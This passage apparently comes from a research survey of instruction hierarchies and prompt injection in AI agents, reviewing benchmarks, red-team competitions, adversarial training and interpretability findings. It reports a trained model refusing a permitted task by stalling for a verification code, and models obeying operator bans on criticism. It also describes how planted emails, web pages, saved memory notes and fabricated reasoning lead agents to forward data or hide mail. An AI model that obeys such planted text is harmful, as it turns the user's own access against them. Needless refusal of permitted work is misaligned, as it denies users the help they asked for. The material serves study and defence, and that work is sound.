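If Cᵢ covers a role's whole message, this rule discards too much. When the operator requires English and the customer asks for three sentences in French, no response satisfies both messages, so the rule would drop the three-sentence limit along with the French. In *Hierarchical Alignment*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) avoid this by splitting messages into single instructions and marking the pairs that contradict each other. A solver, a program for logic problems, then picks the compatible set with the greatest total weight. Each rank weighs far more than the one below it, so if the factor is 100, one system instruction outweighs 99 conflicting user instructions. In the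 example, the solver would keep the English and the three-sentence limit and drop only the French.

### What the first independent tests found

In *IHEval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on 3,538 examples from nine tasks. Each task came in three versions. One put all the instructions in a single user message, another spread compatible instructions over several sources, and the last made the sources conflict. In one conflict, the system prompt asked for the verbs in the user's text, and the text included a request for a Spanish translation. A model scored well on the conflicts only if it followed the higher-ranking source.

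| Model | Single message | Several sources, no conflict | Several sources, conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.9 | 91.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 87.6 | 85.7 | 47.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.6 | 84.2 | 44.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 85.9 | 85.1 | 30.7 |
| Mistral Large | 87.5 | 86.3 | 29.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.3 | 78.8 | 14.0 |

GPT-4o probably did best because OpenAI had trained it on the hierarchy. In most failures, the model obeyed only the lower-ranking instruction, but some models tried to follow both, as when Claude 3 Sonnet listed the verbs in Spanish.

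The wording of an instruction also mattered, although only its source should have. Models obeyed the higher-ranking instruction more often when its wording was stricter, and less often when the conflicting one was stricter. A paragraph explaining the ranking raised Llama's score on conflicting instructions only from 14.0 to 17.1, and GPT-4o did slightly worse with it on several kinds of task.

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) tested simpler conflicts. It combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible requirements, such as at least ten sentences and fewer than five, and put one requirement in the system prompt and the other in the user message. Given one requirement alone, the six models met it 75 to 91 percent of the time. When the two conflicted, the models followed the system prompt in 9.6 percent (Qwen-7B) to 45.8 percent (GPT-4o mini)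 of responses on average, and they seldom mentioned the conflict. They also favored some requirements regardless of which message contained them. All six, for example, tended to use lowercase rather than capitals.

Geng and colleagues then put both requirements in the user message and attributed them to people or publications of different standing. The table shows how often three of the models followed the requirement from the higher-ranking source, among responses that met exactly one of the two.

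| Model | System prompt over user | CEO over intern | *Nature* over a blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

Every social cue scored higher than the system prompt, and Geng and colleagues conclude that models respond more to social standing than to formal roles. The table is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because each requirement took each label in turn, so a model that ignored the labels would score about 50 percent. Against that baseline, the CEO's title hardly affected Qwen, and Claude sided with the intern more often than with the CEO. Only the majority's backing worked on all three models. The experiment also never set a user message from a "CEO" against a system prompt, so it doesn't show that an attacker could override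 an operator by claiming authority.

### Newer models and tool output

By July 2026, many models handled conflicts between the system prompt and the user well, but conflicts between the user and tool output remained harder. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), from the AI security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflict scenarios. In some, the user asks for something that the system prompt rules out. In the others, a tool returns text, such as an email or web page, containing an instruction that the user never gave. Some of these simulate whole jobs in coding, retail or health support, in which the model chooses its own tool calls. On average, models followed the system prompt over the user 84.6 percent of the time and the user's request over tool output 69.6 percent of the time.

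| Model | System prompt upheld against user | User upheld against tool output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Grok 4.20, with reasoning | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |

Since these models came out, their makers have released stronger ones. The tests differ too much from those of 2025 for an exact comparison, but the best models have clearly improved a lot. The results for Grok 4.20 show why an operator whose assistant reads outside text should separately test how it handles that text.

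Models upheld some requirements much more often than others. They were worst at resisting instructions in tool output about the form of the reply, such as its language or an added disclaimer, which they resisted only 49.8 percent of the time. They resisted attempts to make them disclose information 80.3 percent of the time. When the user's instructions conflicted with a ban on tools, models obeyed the ban 89.5 percent of the time if it covered one particular tool, but only 53.2 percent of the time if it covered all tools.

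A detailed warning in the system prompt about instructions in tool output raised average resistance from 63.4 to 76.2 percent, but the effect varied widely by model. Grok 4.20 rose from 31.0 to 88.9 percent, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite started at almost the same level and reached only 35.2 percent.

The models that passed usually still did the user's task. In a sample of 10,000 responses that resisted an instruction in tool output, a judge model rated 79 percent as completing the user's task fully and another 17 percent as completing most of it. All these scenarios come from fixed templates, and attackers who adapt their text to a particular agent can succeed more often.

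### Missed conflicts and wrong decisions

A model may obey the wrong instruction because it never detected the conflict, or because it detected it and resolved it wrongly. To find out which, Zeng (2025) examined the activations of Llama 3.1 8B in *Who is In Charge?*, using 120,000 prompts modelled on those of Geng and colleagues. A simple classifier could predict well which requirement would win from the activations just before the model began to reply. The activations were already strongly predictive by about the tenth of the model's 32 layers, so the model seems to select which requirement to follow before it writes anything.

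Zeng then estimated how much the words of each requirement pushed the model towards or away from the first token of its reply. Zeng counted a conflict as detected if the two requirements pushed in opposite directions. This happened in 25.6 percent of conflicts between the system prompt and the user, and the system prompt won only 10.9 percent of those. It happened in fewer of the conflicts between a majority and a minority, 16.4 percent, but the majority won 71.7 percent of those.

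By this measure, Llama failed to detect most conflicts between the system prompt and the user, and usually resolved the rest in the user's favour. Training that only improved detection would therefore not have been enough. The measure is rough because it uses a single token and leaves out everything the model computes later in its reply.

Reasoning models, which write out their thoughts before answering, offer another kind of evidence. Kariyappa and Suh took conflicts from IHEval, inserted up to eight harmless exchanges between the system prompt and the conflicting request, and had a judge model find where the reasoning behind each failure first went wrong. They distinguish three kinds of failure:

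- **Identification:** the reasoning leaves out or misstates an instruction that the model should have followed.
- **Resolution:** the reasoning mentions the relevant instructions but misses the conflict between them or ranks them wrongly.
- **Realization:** the reasoning reaches the right decision, but the answer breaks it.

The most common failure depended on the model, the task and the length of the conversation. On formatting rules, Qwen3.6-35B mostly failed at resolution when the two instructions were close together. As the conversation grew longer, it more often failed to mention the system prompt's rule at all. When a user tried to extract a secret or gain access, Qwen still mostly failed at resolution, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly failed at realization. In one example, a model wrote in its reasoning that it must not reveal a secret code, then restated its instructions in another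 form, including the code.

These results can't show whether models more often miss a conflict or rank the instructions wrongly, because both count as resolution failures. In a smaller experiment, Gemma 4 31B could recognise a conflict when asked about it, but often didn't act on it while answering. The system prompt told it to respond only in English, and the user's last message asked for the previous response in French. After one inserted exchange, Gemma kept to English 61.7 percent of the time, and after eight it never did. But when the researchers asked only whether the user's message conflicted with a higher-ranking instruction, Gemma answered correctly almost every time, even in the longest conversations.

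A model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what it computes. Jeripity Venkata found that a model could list the same facts in support of opposite answers. The evidence for realization failures, where the answer doesn't match the decision stated in the reasoning, is the easiest to trust because anyone can compare the two.

### Training against an attacker

The first hierarchy training used a fixed collection of examples, so a model could learn to recognise those attacks without learning the ranking. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries various responses and training makes the successful ones more likely. They trained GPT-5-Mini as follows:

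1. A language model writes a task in advance. The task contains a high-ranking instruction, such as never to reveal a certain PIN, an empty slot for a lower-ranking message, and a short program that checks whether a response obeys the instruction. The researchers keep the task only if the program correctly sorts a set of good and bad sample responses, and they then review it by hand.
2. An attacker model without safety guardrails reads the instruction and writes a message for the slot, aiming to make GPT-5-Mini break the instruction.
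3. The attacker tries the message on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, sees whether it worked and revises it, up to a fixed number of tries.
4. GPT-5-Mini responds several times to the attacker's final message, and the program marks each response as a pass or a fail.
5. The training algorithm changes GPT-5-Mini's weights to make passing responses more likely. The attacker's weights stay the same, but its messages get harder because it now has to beat a better opponent.

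Guo and colleagues kept the tasks easy so that a failure would mean the model had obeyed the wrong source, not that the task was too hard for it. They graded the responses with programs because a model can learn to exploit the mistakes of a model that grades it.

A model could also score well on many of these tasks by refusing everything that mentions a password. The researchers therefore added requests that look forbidden but aren't, such as a question about a password that the system prompt describes as not confidential, and counted refusals of them as failures. When they left these tasks out, average robustness, the share of conflicts in which the model obeyed the higher-ranking instruction, rose from 94.1 to 95.7 percent. But the model's average score on harmless requests fell from 95.0 to 83.1 percent, and its helpfulness on sensitive topics fell from 77.3 to 61.3 percent.

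Training on all the tasks raised average robustness across 16 benchmarks from 84.1 to 94.1 percent. Some of these benchmarks used kinds of conflict that were not in the training data. With a safety policy in the system prompt, unsafe behaviour in conversations on sensitive topics fell from 6.6 to 0.7 percent. This drop shows that the model followed a written policy more faithfully, so it would probably follow a bad policy more faithfully too.

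The training hardly changed the model's scores on science and mathematics questions, but the share of chats in which judges preferred its response to that of o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71 to 66 percent. A score meant to reflect users' preferences also fell, from 0.46 to 0.40.

The trained model also held up better against people who could adapt their attacks. The researchers recruited 127 people and offered shared bounties, usually $510, for breaking particular kinds of task. The attackers succeeded on 36.2 percent of their tasks against the original model and 11.7 percent against the trained one, even though they made about 60 percent more attempts per task against the trained model. Having the model check its own responses for violations lowered the rate to 7.1 percent. In a separate test, the researchers trained an attacker model against the finished GPT-5-Mini, with GPT-5-Mini's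 weights fixed. The attacker's success rate started low and climbed gradually, so a persistent attacker can still find ways to get around the ranking.

### When the operator's instructions are harmful

A model that follows the ranking perfectly is only as trustworthy as whoever writes the highest-ranking instructions. Suppose the email assistant's operator tells it to leave complaints about the operator's own products out of every summary. If a customer asks for all complaints, the ranking alone favours the operator. Benchmarks reward such obedience. The benchmark by McCauley and colleagues includes system prompts that forbid criticism of a brand, and models complied 96.4 percent of the time. That may be harmless in a shop's chatbot, but the same obedience could keep a customer from hearing about a dangerous fault.

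OpenAI places its own rules above the developer's. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* ranks OpenAI first, then the developer, then the user, and lists preventing serious harm to users and others as one of the company's goals. The first version, announced in *Introducing the Model Spec* in 2024, left all remaining power to developers and users, "subject to its rules". A developer may therefore restrict the assistant to one job or give it a particular manner, but can't authorise anything OpenAI's rules forbid.

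This protects users only if OpenAI's rules cover the harmful instruction and the model obeys them over the operator's. There is some evidence on the model's obedience. On conflicts that people had written to test earlier OpenAI models, Guo and colleagues measured how often GPT-5-Mini followed the higher-ranking side before and after training:

| Conflict | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
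| OpenAI's rank against the user | 84% | 95% |
| The operator's rank against the user | 83% | 95% |
| OpenAI's rank against the operator | 86% | 86% |

On these tests, the training made the model more likely to follow operators when users disagreed with them, but no more likely to follow instructions with OpenAI's rank, which act as a check on operators, when operators disagreed with those. The conflicts weren't chosen to represent harmful operators, so the figures don't measure how often users would be harmed.

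Testing whether the rules cover the right cases is harder. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, accepts that a strict chain of command makes practical sense for now, but criticizes many of OpenAI's examples as too easy because every consideration supports the same answer. It calls for examples that show where the boundary is. An instruction to leave out complaints is a harder case, since an operator can have legitimate reasons for limiting what an assistant discusses.

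A model could instead judge for itself whether each operator instruction harms the user, and disobey those that do. This would catch harms that no rule anticipates, but a user could try to get round a legitimate restriction by arguing that it was harmful, and the model would have to evaluate the argument without being able to check the facts. A short list of protections that no operator can remove is less vulnerable to such arguments, but covers fewer harms.

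Model makers can close some of those gaps outside the model. In one example from the first Model Spec, a user who says they own a shop asks about common shoplifting methods. OpenAI wanted the model to answer and relied on its usage policies to deal with any misuse, since they allow it to act against the user's account. A model maker can deal with abusive operators in the same way if it finds out what is in their system prompts.

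## Why can text meant as data be obeyed as a command?

A model can apply the instruction hierarchy only if it can tell who wrote each piece of text. The email assistant receives the words of the operator, the customer and the stranger as one sequence of tokens, so the stranger's paragraph about the sales figures can influence its next action in the same way as the customer's request.

### From the inbox to the outbox

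Suppose the customer asks for a summary of the morning's mail. If the stranger's attack works, it works like this:

1. The model searches the inbox, and the program adds the stranger's email to the context with the others, between the markers for tool output.
2. The word "send" gets the same token number in the email as in the operator's instructions, and the model begins by turning it into the same vector.
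3. Through self-attention, the scores for the next token depend on the system prompt, the customer's request and the emails all at once.
4. The stranger's paragraph raises the scores of the tokens that begin a call to the mail-sending tool. If the program draws those tokens, the model goes on to fill in the outside address and the sales figures, perhaps after another search to find them.
5. The program recognises a correctly written call and sends the mail. Nothing in the call records which part of the context caused it.

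The markers around the emails are tokens too. Training can make a model less likely to obey the text between them, but that text must still affect the scores for the assistant to summarise it. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) calls the trained ranking "a preference, not a partition". Legitimate evidence also changes a model's behaviour, so *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a model can't identify hostile text by checking whether the text changed its behaviour.

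A model can obey text meant as data even when nobody is attacking it. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) set up a simulated email client with the model Phi-3-medium. They told the model never to act on requests found in emails, then asked it to summarise some. One was a friendly message about a team event whose sender asked for a quick email confirming receipt, and the model sent the confirmation.

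In 2023, Greshake and colleagues gave the first full account of what attackers could do with this weakness. They built a test assistant that could read and send email and look up contacts, and showed that one planted email could make it forward the attack to other people. They also found that Bing Chat ended the conversation when a user typed a known jailbreak, but obeyed the same kind of text when it arrived on a web page. Attackers often needed to state only a goal, such as persuading the user to reveal their name, and the model generated its own way of pursuing it.

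### Why the fix for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. A program first sends the database a command with a blank in it, such as a request to find the customer named in the blank. It then sends the name separately. If an attacker types a command to delete all records instead of a name, the database searches for a customer whose name matches that text. The database has already fixed the command, so nothing in the blank can change it.

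In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two attacks is dangerous because it leads security staff to expect an equivalent fix. A database handles commands and values differently, so programmers can enforce the difference, but in a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers use delimiters, warnings and special training to try to add a distinction that the underlying process doesn't make.

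David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who doesn't have them. The email assistant is allowed to send mail from the customer's account and the stranger isn't, so the stranger gets the assistant to do it. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to limit what a confused model can do. A language model may be a poor choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

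### Measuring the separation

To measure how well a model separates instructions from data, Zverev and colleagues treat it as a function g with two inputs, a task s and some data d. They take a further instruction x, which they call a probe, and compare what happens when it is part of the task with what happens when it is part of the data:

separation = average of D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) )

D measures how different the two output distributions are. If a model joined its inputs and ignored where each came from, the two distributions would be the same and its separation would be zero.

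Nobody can compute this average over all possible texts, so the researchers made a test with 9,160 items. In one item, the task is to classify the sentiment of a paragraph about a failed product launch, and the probe is a question about what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the reply, the model has almost certainly answered the probe. The practical score is the share of probes that a model leaves unanswered when they are part of the data, counting only the probes it answers when they are part of the task.

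GPT-4 scored only 20.8 percent with a plain prompt, but 95.3 percent with the best of several prompts that marked the data and told the model not to obey it. GPT-4 had also helped to write the test, which may have given it an advantage. The seven open models benefited less from prompting:

| Method | Separation, average of seven open models | Probes answered when part of the task |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 37.5% | 67.8% |
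| Best written prompt | 52.6% | 62.3% |
| Automatically optimised prompt | 44.7% | 69.9% |
| Further training | 95.5% | 50.0% |

Further training nearly solved the problem on this test, but the models then carried out fewer of their intended instructions. The plain-prompt scores probably understate how well the models could separate instructions from data, because the test put the data in the user message, where chat models learn to expect requests. More capable models were not better at this separation, and within model families the weaker model usually scored higher, perhaps because it struggled to do two tasks at once.

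### Mistaking who is speaking

A low separation score doesn't show whether the model recognises the stranger's paragraph as tool output and obeys it anyway, or processes it as if the customer had written it. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) looked for the answer in the activations of four open models with 20 to 120 billion weights.

In one experiment, researchers wrapped each passage of ordinary web text in the markers for five different roles in turn, including user, tool and the model's own reasoning. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's activations. Since the words were the same in every role, the classifier could learn only from differences that the markers caused in the activations.

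When the researchers put real user messages under the tool marker, the classifiers still gave the user role an average probability of 76 to 88 percent, and the tool role never more than 20 percent. The text's style and its marker both affected the same internal signal, but style had the larger effect. A passage that sounded like a model's reasoning scored 85 percent as reasoning with the correct markers, 83 percent with none and 85 percent with user markers.

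The signal also predicted whether attacks would succeed. The researchers hid a command to upload a private file in web pages that an agent had to summarise. They kept the command fixed and varied the text around it in 212 ways, some of which attributed the command to the user. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2 percent of the time when the classifier scored the command as least like user text and 70 percent when it scored it as most like user text. The relationship held even among versions that attributed the command to the same source.

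In another experiment, the researchers added fabricated reasoning to harmful requests and tested them on six OpenAI models, including GPT-5. The models complied 61 percent of the time, but only 10 percent of the time when the fabricated text made the same argument in a different style. In the first style, an absurd argument worked about as well as a plausible one, which suggests that the models treated the text as their own conclusion without evaluating it.

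Role confusion explains how a model could learn the instruction hierarchy well and still fail, since it may misidentify the source of an instruction and so give it the wrong priority. It can't be the only cause of these failures, because some of the models that Kariyappa and Suh studied correctly identified the conflicting instructions in their reasoning and then ranked them wrongly.

Ye and colleagues also conclude that models which resist injection have mostly memorised familiar attacks. Their evidence is too narrow to support this, because they measured the internal signal in only four open models. Training GPT-5-Mini on the hierarchy improved its results on kinds of conflict missing from its training data, so models can learn something more general than a list of attacks.

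### What gives planted text its pull

How closely a text resembles user text to the model depends heavily on who it claims to come from. Of the versions that Ye and colleagues tried, 24 percent claimed to come from the user, and these made up all of the top 5 percent by resemblance to user text. Imitating the layout of a chat can have a similar effect. If a plain claim about the source produces much the same internal signal as a real role marker, an attacker doesn't have to forge the marker.

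Position affects how models process the operator's text too. In long contexts, the internal signal for "system prompt" weakened steadily with distance from the beginning, and inserting system markers further down did not restore it. But within a single document, position may hardly matter. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) tested instructions planted in README files, which explain how to install software, and found that attacks succeeded at a high rate wherever the instructions appeared in the file. An agent reads such a file to follow it, so a planted instruction looks like another installation step.

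An injection is also more likely to work when the user leaves more of the decision to the content. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found that attacks succeeded much more often when a request left the action itself to a document than when it specified the action, whether or not it also specified the details. If the user says "do whatever Anna's email asks", the model has no specified action to check a planted instruction against, as it would if the user had said "Pay Anna £40".

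The surrounding text can also weaken an attack. Greshake and colleagues planted instructions in code comments to influence a code-completion tool. The attack worked in small examples but was much less effective inside larger programs.

### How an injection outlasts the conversation

An injection doesn't change the model's weights, so its effect normally ends with the context that contains it. It can last longer if the agent can save notes for later sessions. Suppose the stranger's email contains an instruction to remember that invoices should always be copied to a certain address. If the assistant saves this as a note, the program may put the note into the context next week, when the email is no longer there.

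Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this with a GPT-4 assistant that had a simple memory. The planted text made the assistant save part of the attack to that memory. After a reset, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory. It then resumed the planted behaviour, a harmless pirate accent. The researchers also warned that if several applications share a memory, an injection in one can spread to the others.

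Saving the text can make its origin harder to recognise. The stranger's request arrived as tool output, but the saved note may later appear as a fact about the customer's preferences, written in the assistant's own words. Deleting the original email won't remove the note. An application could label each note with its source, but the label would have to stay attached through every summary and every new session. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) sets the same requirement for labels on sensitive data.

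### When the user wants the email obeyed

All this seems to suggest a simple rule, that a model should never obey anything in its data. Zverev and colleagues start from nearly that position, writing that a model must treat additional inputs "only as passive data". But a customer may want the assistant to do what an email asks. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 78 papers on attacks and defences and concluded that most of them overlook such cases. They call a task context-dependent if the right action depends on what the agent finds along the way, and distinguish five kinds. For the email assistant, these might be:

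| Task | Example | What planted text could change |
|---|---|---|
| Use a named tool | Look the sender up in my contacts | The tool that the assistant calls |
| Fill in a value | Pay the attached invoice | The account number |
| Follow a condition | Accept the invitation if the room is free | Whether the room seems to be free |
| Work out a result | Reply to the cheapest of three suppliers | The comparison |
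| Follow delegated instructions | Do what the landlord's email asks | The list of things to do |

By their count, 34 of the 41 defences they reviewed can't support such tasks, because those defences accept only the user's prompt as a source of authority. The tests researchers use have hidden this limitation. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo, a widely used test of agents, require the agent to change its plan in response to what it reads. An agent can therefore do well on AgentDojo by ignoring every outside instruction. On real websites most such instructions are harmless and many are necessary, such as a request to log in before paying. An agent may be right to trust a sentence on the shop's checkout page but not the same sentence in a customer review.

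Training can make a model too suspicious of such guidance. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) asked models to change a password, which required a verification code that the available tools could retrieve. The original model fetched the code and changed the password. A model trained to resist injection stopped and asked the user for the code, although its instructions were to complete the task without help. Its training had often penalised acting on planted instructions but had seldom rewarded acting on legitimate ones. With added training scenarios that required following legitimate guidance, models learned to finish such tasks while still resisting injections, at least against static attacks, so models can learn part of the distinction between legitimate and planted instructions.

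The distinction is harder to write down as a rule. *AgentWatcher* (2026), an injection monitor, exempts instructions from a source the user has named. If the user asks the agent to read an email from Alice, the monitor doesn't count instructions in that email as injections. This prevents many false alarms, but the monitor also misses instructions from an attacker who has taken over Alice's account. If the user asks the email assistant to read the stranger's email, the same rule could exempt the paragraph the monitor should catch.

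Some attacks would remain possible even if commands were perfectly separated from data. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* distinguishes mistaking data for a command from what it calls judgment manipulation, in which the attacker influences a decision that has to be based on the data. A false account number on an invoice contains no command, but the customer's money still goes to the wrong person. In Wang and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o-mini, the strongest defences stopped nearly all attempts to make the agent use a forbidden tool, but hardly helped when the attack changed a value, a condition or a calculation, because the resulting tool call looked legitimate.

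### Is the problem unsolvable?

David C thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. In June 2026 Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the security organisation OWASP, called it an unsolved architectural problem (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) offer a proof that perfect prevention is impossible inside current kinds of model, in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*.

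They require a model's decisions about refusing, calling tools and saving memories to depend only on what outside text means, not on how it is worded or encoded. If the assistant doesn't forward mail when the stranger asks plainly, it must not forward mail when the same request is written in code or has meaningless characters added.

Their argument begins with a model that has to judge from an internal state whether the text behind it is trusted. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

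½ × (1 − TV)

TV is the total variation distance between the states that the two kinds of text produce. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. At 0.9, even the best possible judge is wrong 5 percent of the time. The next step in the argument is that training can cover only a finite number of the endless ways to write the same request, so success on those can't guarantee success on the rest.

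This is a good reason to distrust any claim that training has made a model completely safe, but it doesn't show that every model must fail. A model may correctly handle wordings that did not appear in its training. A model that never called a tool would also meet the requirement for tool calls perfectly, though it would be useless as an agent.

The overlap between internal states is also partly an assumption. Single words certainly overlap at the start, since "send" begins as the same vector whoever wrote it, but the model's later states also reflect the surrounding text and could in principle be fully distinct. Pant and colleagues measured the distance between the two kinds of state in Llama 3.1 8B and found partial separation, but their statistic can't establish whether the distributions overlap. When they tried five types of injection on two small models, both refused the harmful request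 every time, although the injected text changed the length and tone of the replies.

The theorem also doesn't apply to systems that enforce the boundary by other means, such as a separate program that decides which tool calls to allow, or a model that processes trusted and untrusted text along different paths. *ASIDE* (2025) moves toward separate paths by giving instructions and data different starting vectors. If an operator removes the mail-sending tool, no email can make the assistant send mail, even if the model mistakes the email's text for a command.

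Pant and colleagues compare the problem to buffer overflows, in which attackers get a computer to run data as program code. Computers keep code and data in the same memory, and engineers took about three decades to contain these attacks with many layers of protection. One layer marks the memory that users can write to, so that the processor won't execute anything stored there. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) draws on the same precedent but treats a similar separation of instructions and data in language models as an open research problem, with the qualifier "if attainable".

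The comparison gives some hope that engineers can add a boundary to a design that began without one. But an assistant may have to carry out what the landlord's email asks, whereas a processor never has to execute a user's photos. Even if a reliable mark on every token showed that the landlord wrote the request, the model, or a program around it, would still have to work out how much the customer meant to let the landlord decide.

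## How often do injected instructions succeed against current agents?

Success rates vary widely with the test, even for a single model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, describes how the company tested that model. On a benchmark of attacks collected from the public, an attacker with 15 tries had a 1.0 percent chance of success. When a program trained on the test's own coding tasks wrote the attacks, 56.87 percent of single attempts succeeded. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from the same month, reports 8.5 percent at 15 tries for Astra on almost the same benchmark as Anthropic's first.

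These numbers mean little until one knows who wrote the attacks, what they knew about the target, and what counted as a success.

### A public competition

The benchmark grew out of public competitions run by the security company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against agents running on 13 models.

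Each scenario began after the user had made a request and the agent had called some tools. The agent was about to read outside text, such as an email or a comment in a code file, and the participant wrote part of that text. In one scenario, the user wanted to hear about urgent mail, and the participant had to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Participants could see the whole conversation so far and knew which action they had to cause.

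In nearly all the scenarios, the attack also had to stay hidden from the user. Users tend to read only an agent's final reply, so a harmful action is more dangerous when that reply looks normal than when it mentions the action. A program usually checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a judge model checked whether the reply showed any sign of the attack.

Injected instructions sometimes succeeded against every model tested. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0 percent and Kimi K2 at 4.8 percent.

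Across all the models, 8,648 attempts succeeded, or 3.2 percent of the total, which includes attempts that participants abandoned after seeing the agent's reply. Participants submitted 67,634 attempts for judging, and 12.8 percent of those succeeded. Only 0.5 percent of attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, but participants beat it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

The concealment rule lowers the success rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, and about 53 percent of those also passed the check on the reply, which gives the reported success rate of 8.5 percent. For Opus 4.5, only 24 percent of the harmful actions passed that check. The higher rate, which counts all harmful actions, is the relevant one if an attacker wants a customer's sales figures and doesn't care who finds out afterwards.

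Real attackers seldom see the conversation or know which tools the agent has, so Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn. But the rates average over all participants, and a few skilled ones had a disproportionate influence on the results. A skilled attacker with the same information would probably do better than the average. Successes also kept accumulating roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked.

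The success rate also varied by type of agent. On average, attacks succeeded in 4.82 percent of attempts on agents that called tools such as email or shopping functions, 3.13 percent on agents that operated a computer through its screen, and 2.51 percent on coding agents. Models differed widely, however. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 16.2 percent of attempts when it operated a computer, nearly twice the rate when it called tools.

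A model's general ability was a poor guide to how well it resisted injected instructions. The correlation between score on a hard science test and attack success rate was −0.31, too weak to distinguish from chance with 13 models. Perez and Ribeiro's 2022 suspicion that more capable models are more vulnerable doesn't hold across these models, and within the Claude family the most capable model resisted best. Dziemian and colleagues think a maker's training methods matter more than ability.

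### Attacks that carry over to other models

An attacker who can't test attacks on the target model may be able to develop them on a similar one. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks, unchanged, on all 13 models in the competition and two others. The attacks succeeded 53 percent of the time on Qwen3 VL 235B, 45 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 percent on Opus 4.5. They succeeded 16 percent of the time on the newer Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the competition. These rates are much higher than the competition's because every rerun attack had already succeeded against at least one model.

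The 44 attacks in the set that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 percent of the time on each of the other models, but none of the attacks that had worked on Qwen succeeded on Opus 4.5. Developing attacks on a weak model is therefore of little use against a strong one, while an attack that works on the strongest model is likely to work on many others.

Some attacks worked widely with little adaptation. One family of 63 nearly identical texts, which presented the agent's situation as a simulation with its own control panel, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Inserting fabricated reasoning was the most successful general technique, as the experiments by Ye and colleagues on role confusion would suggest. It worked in 4.3 percent of attempts, only slightly more often than other techniques. Most of the models ran with reasoning switched off, so that figure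 may not apply to models that reason before they act.

### The benchmark and its newest figures

Gray Swan turns the attacks from its competitions into a benchmark. The attacks are static, meaning that they are fixed in advance and not adapted to the model under test. The version that Anthropic reports has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, chosen because they worked on many models. For each scenario, Gray Swan estimates the chance that at least one attack succeeds when the model faces 1, 10 or 15 of them.

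| Model | 1 try | 10 tries | 15 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 27.0% |

The two GPT figures come from OpenAI, whose version of the benchmark had 1,810 attacks. Most other leading models in Anthropic's comparison fell between 24 and 53 percent at 15 tries. Fable 5.1's few failures came mainly when it operated a computer through the screen (4.1 percent at 15 tries). The figure was 0.3 percent in coding and zero with other tools.

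Small differences between companies' scores are not very meaningful here, because the test conditions varied. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without Anthropic's filters for injected text, but tested Astra with safeguards enabled. It tested other companies' models through their public services, which may add their own protections. Models that were targets in the competitions also tend to score worse because participants tailored attacks to them, so Anthropic leaves those models out of its comparison.

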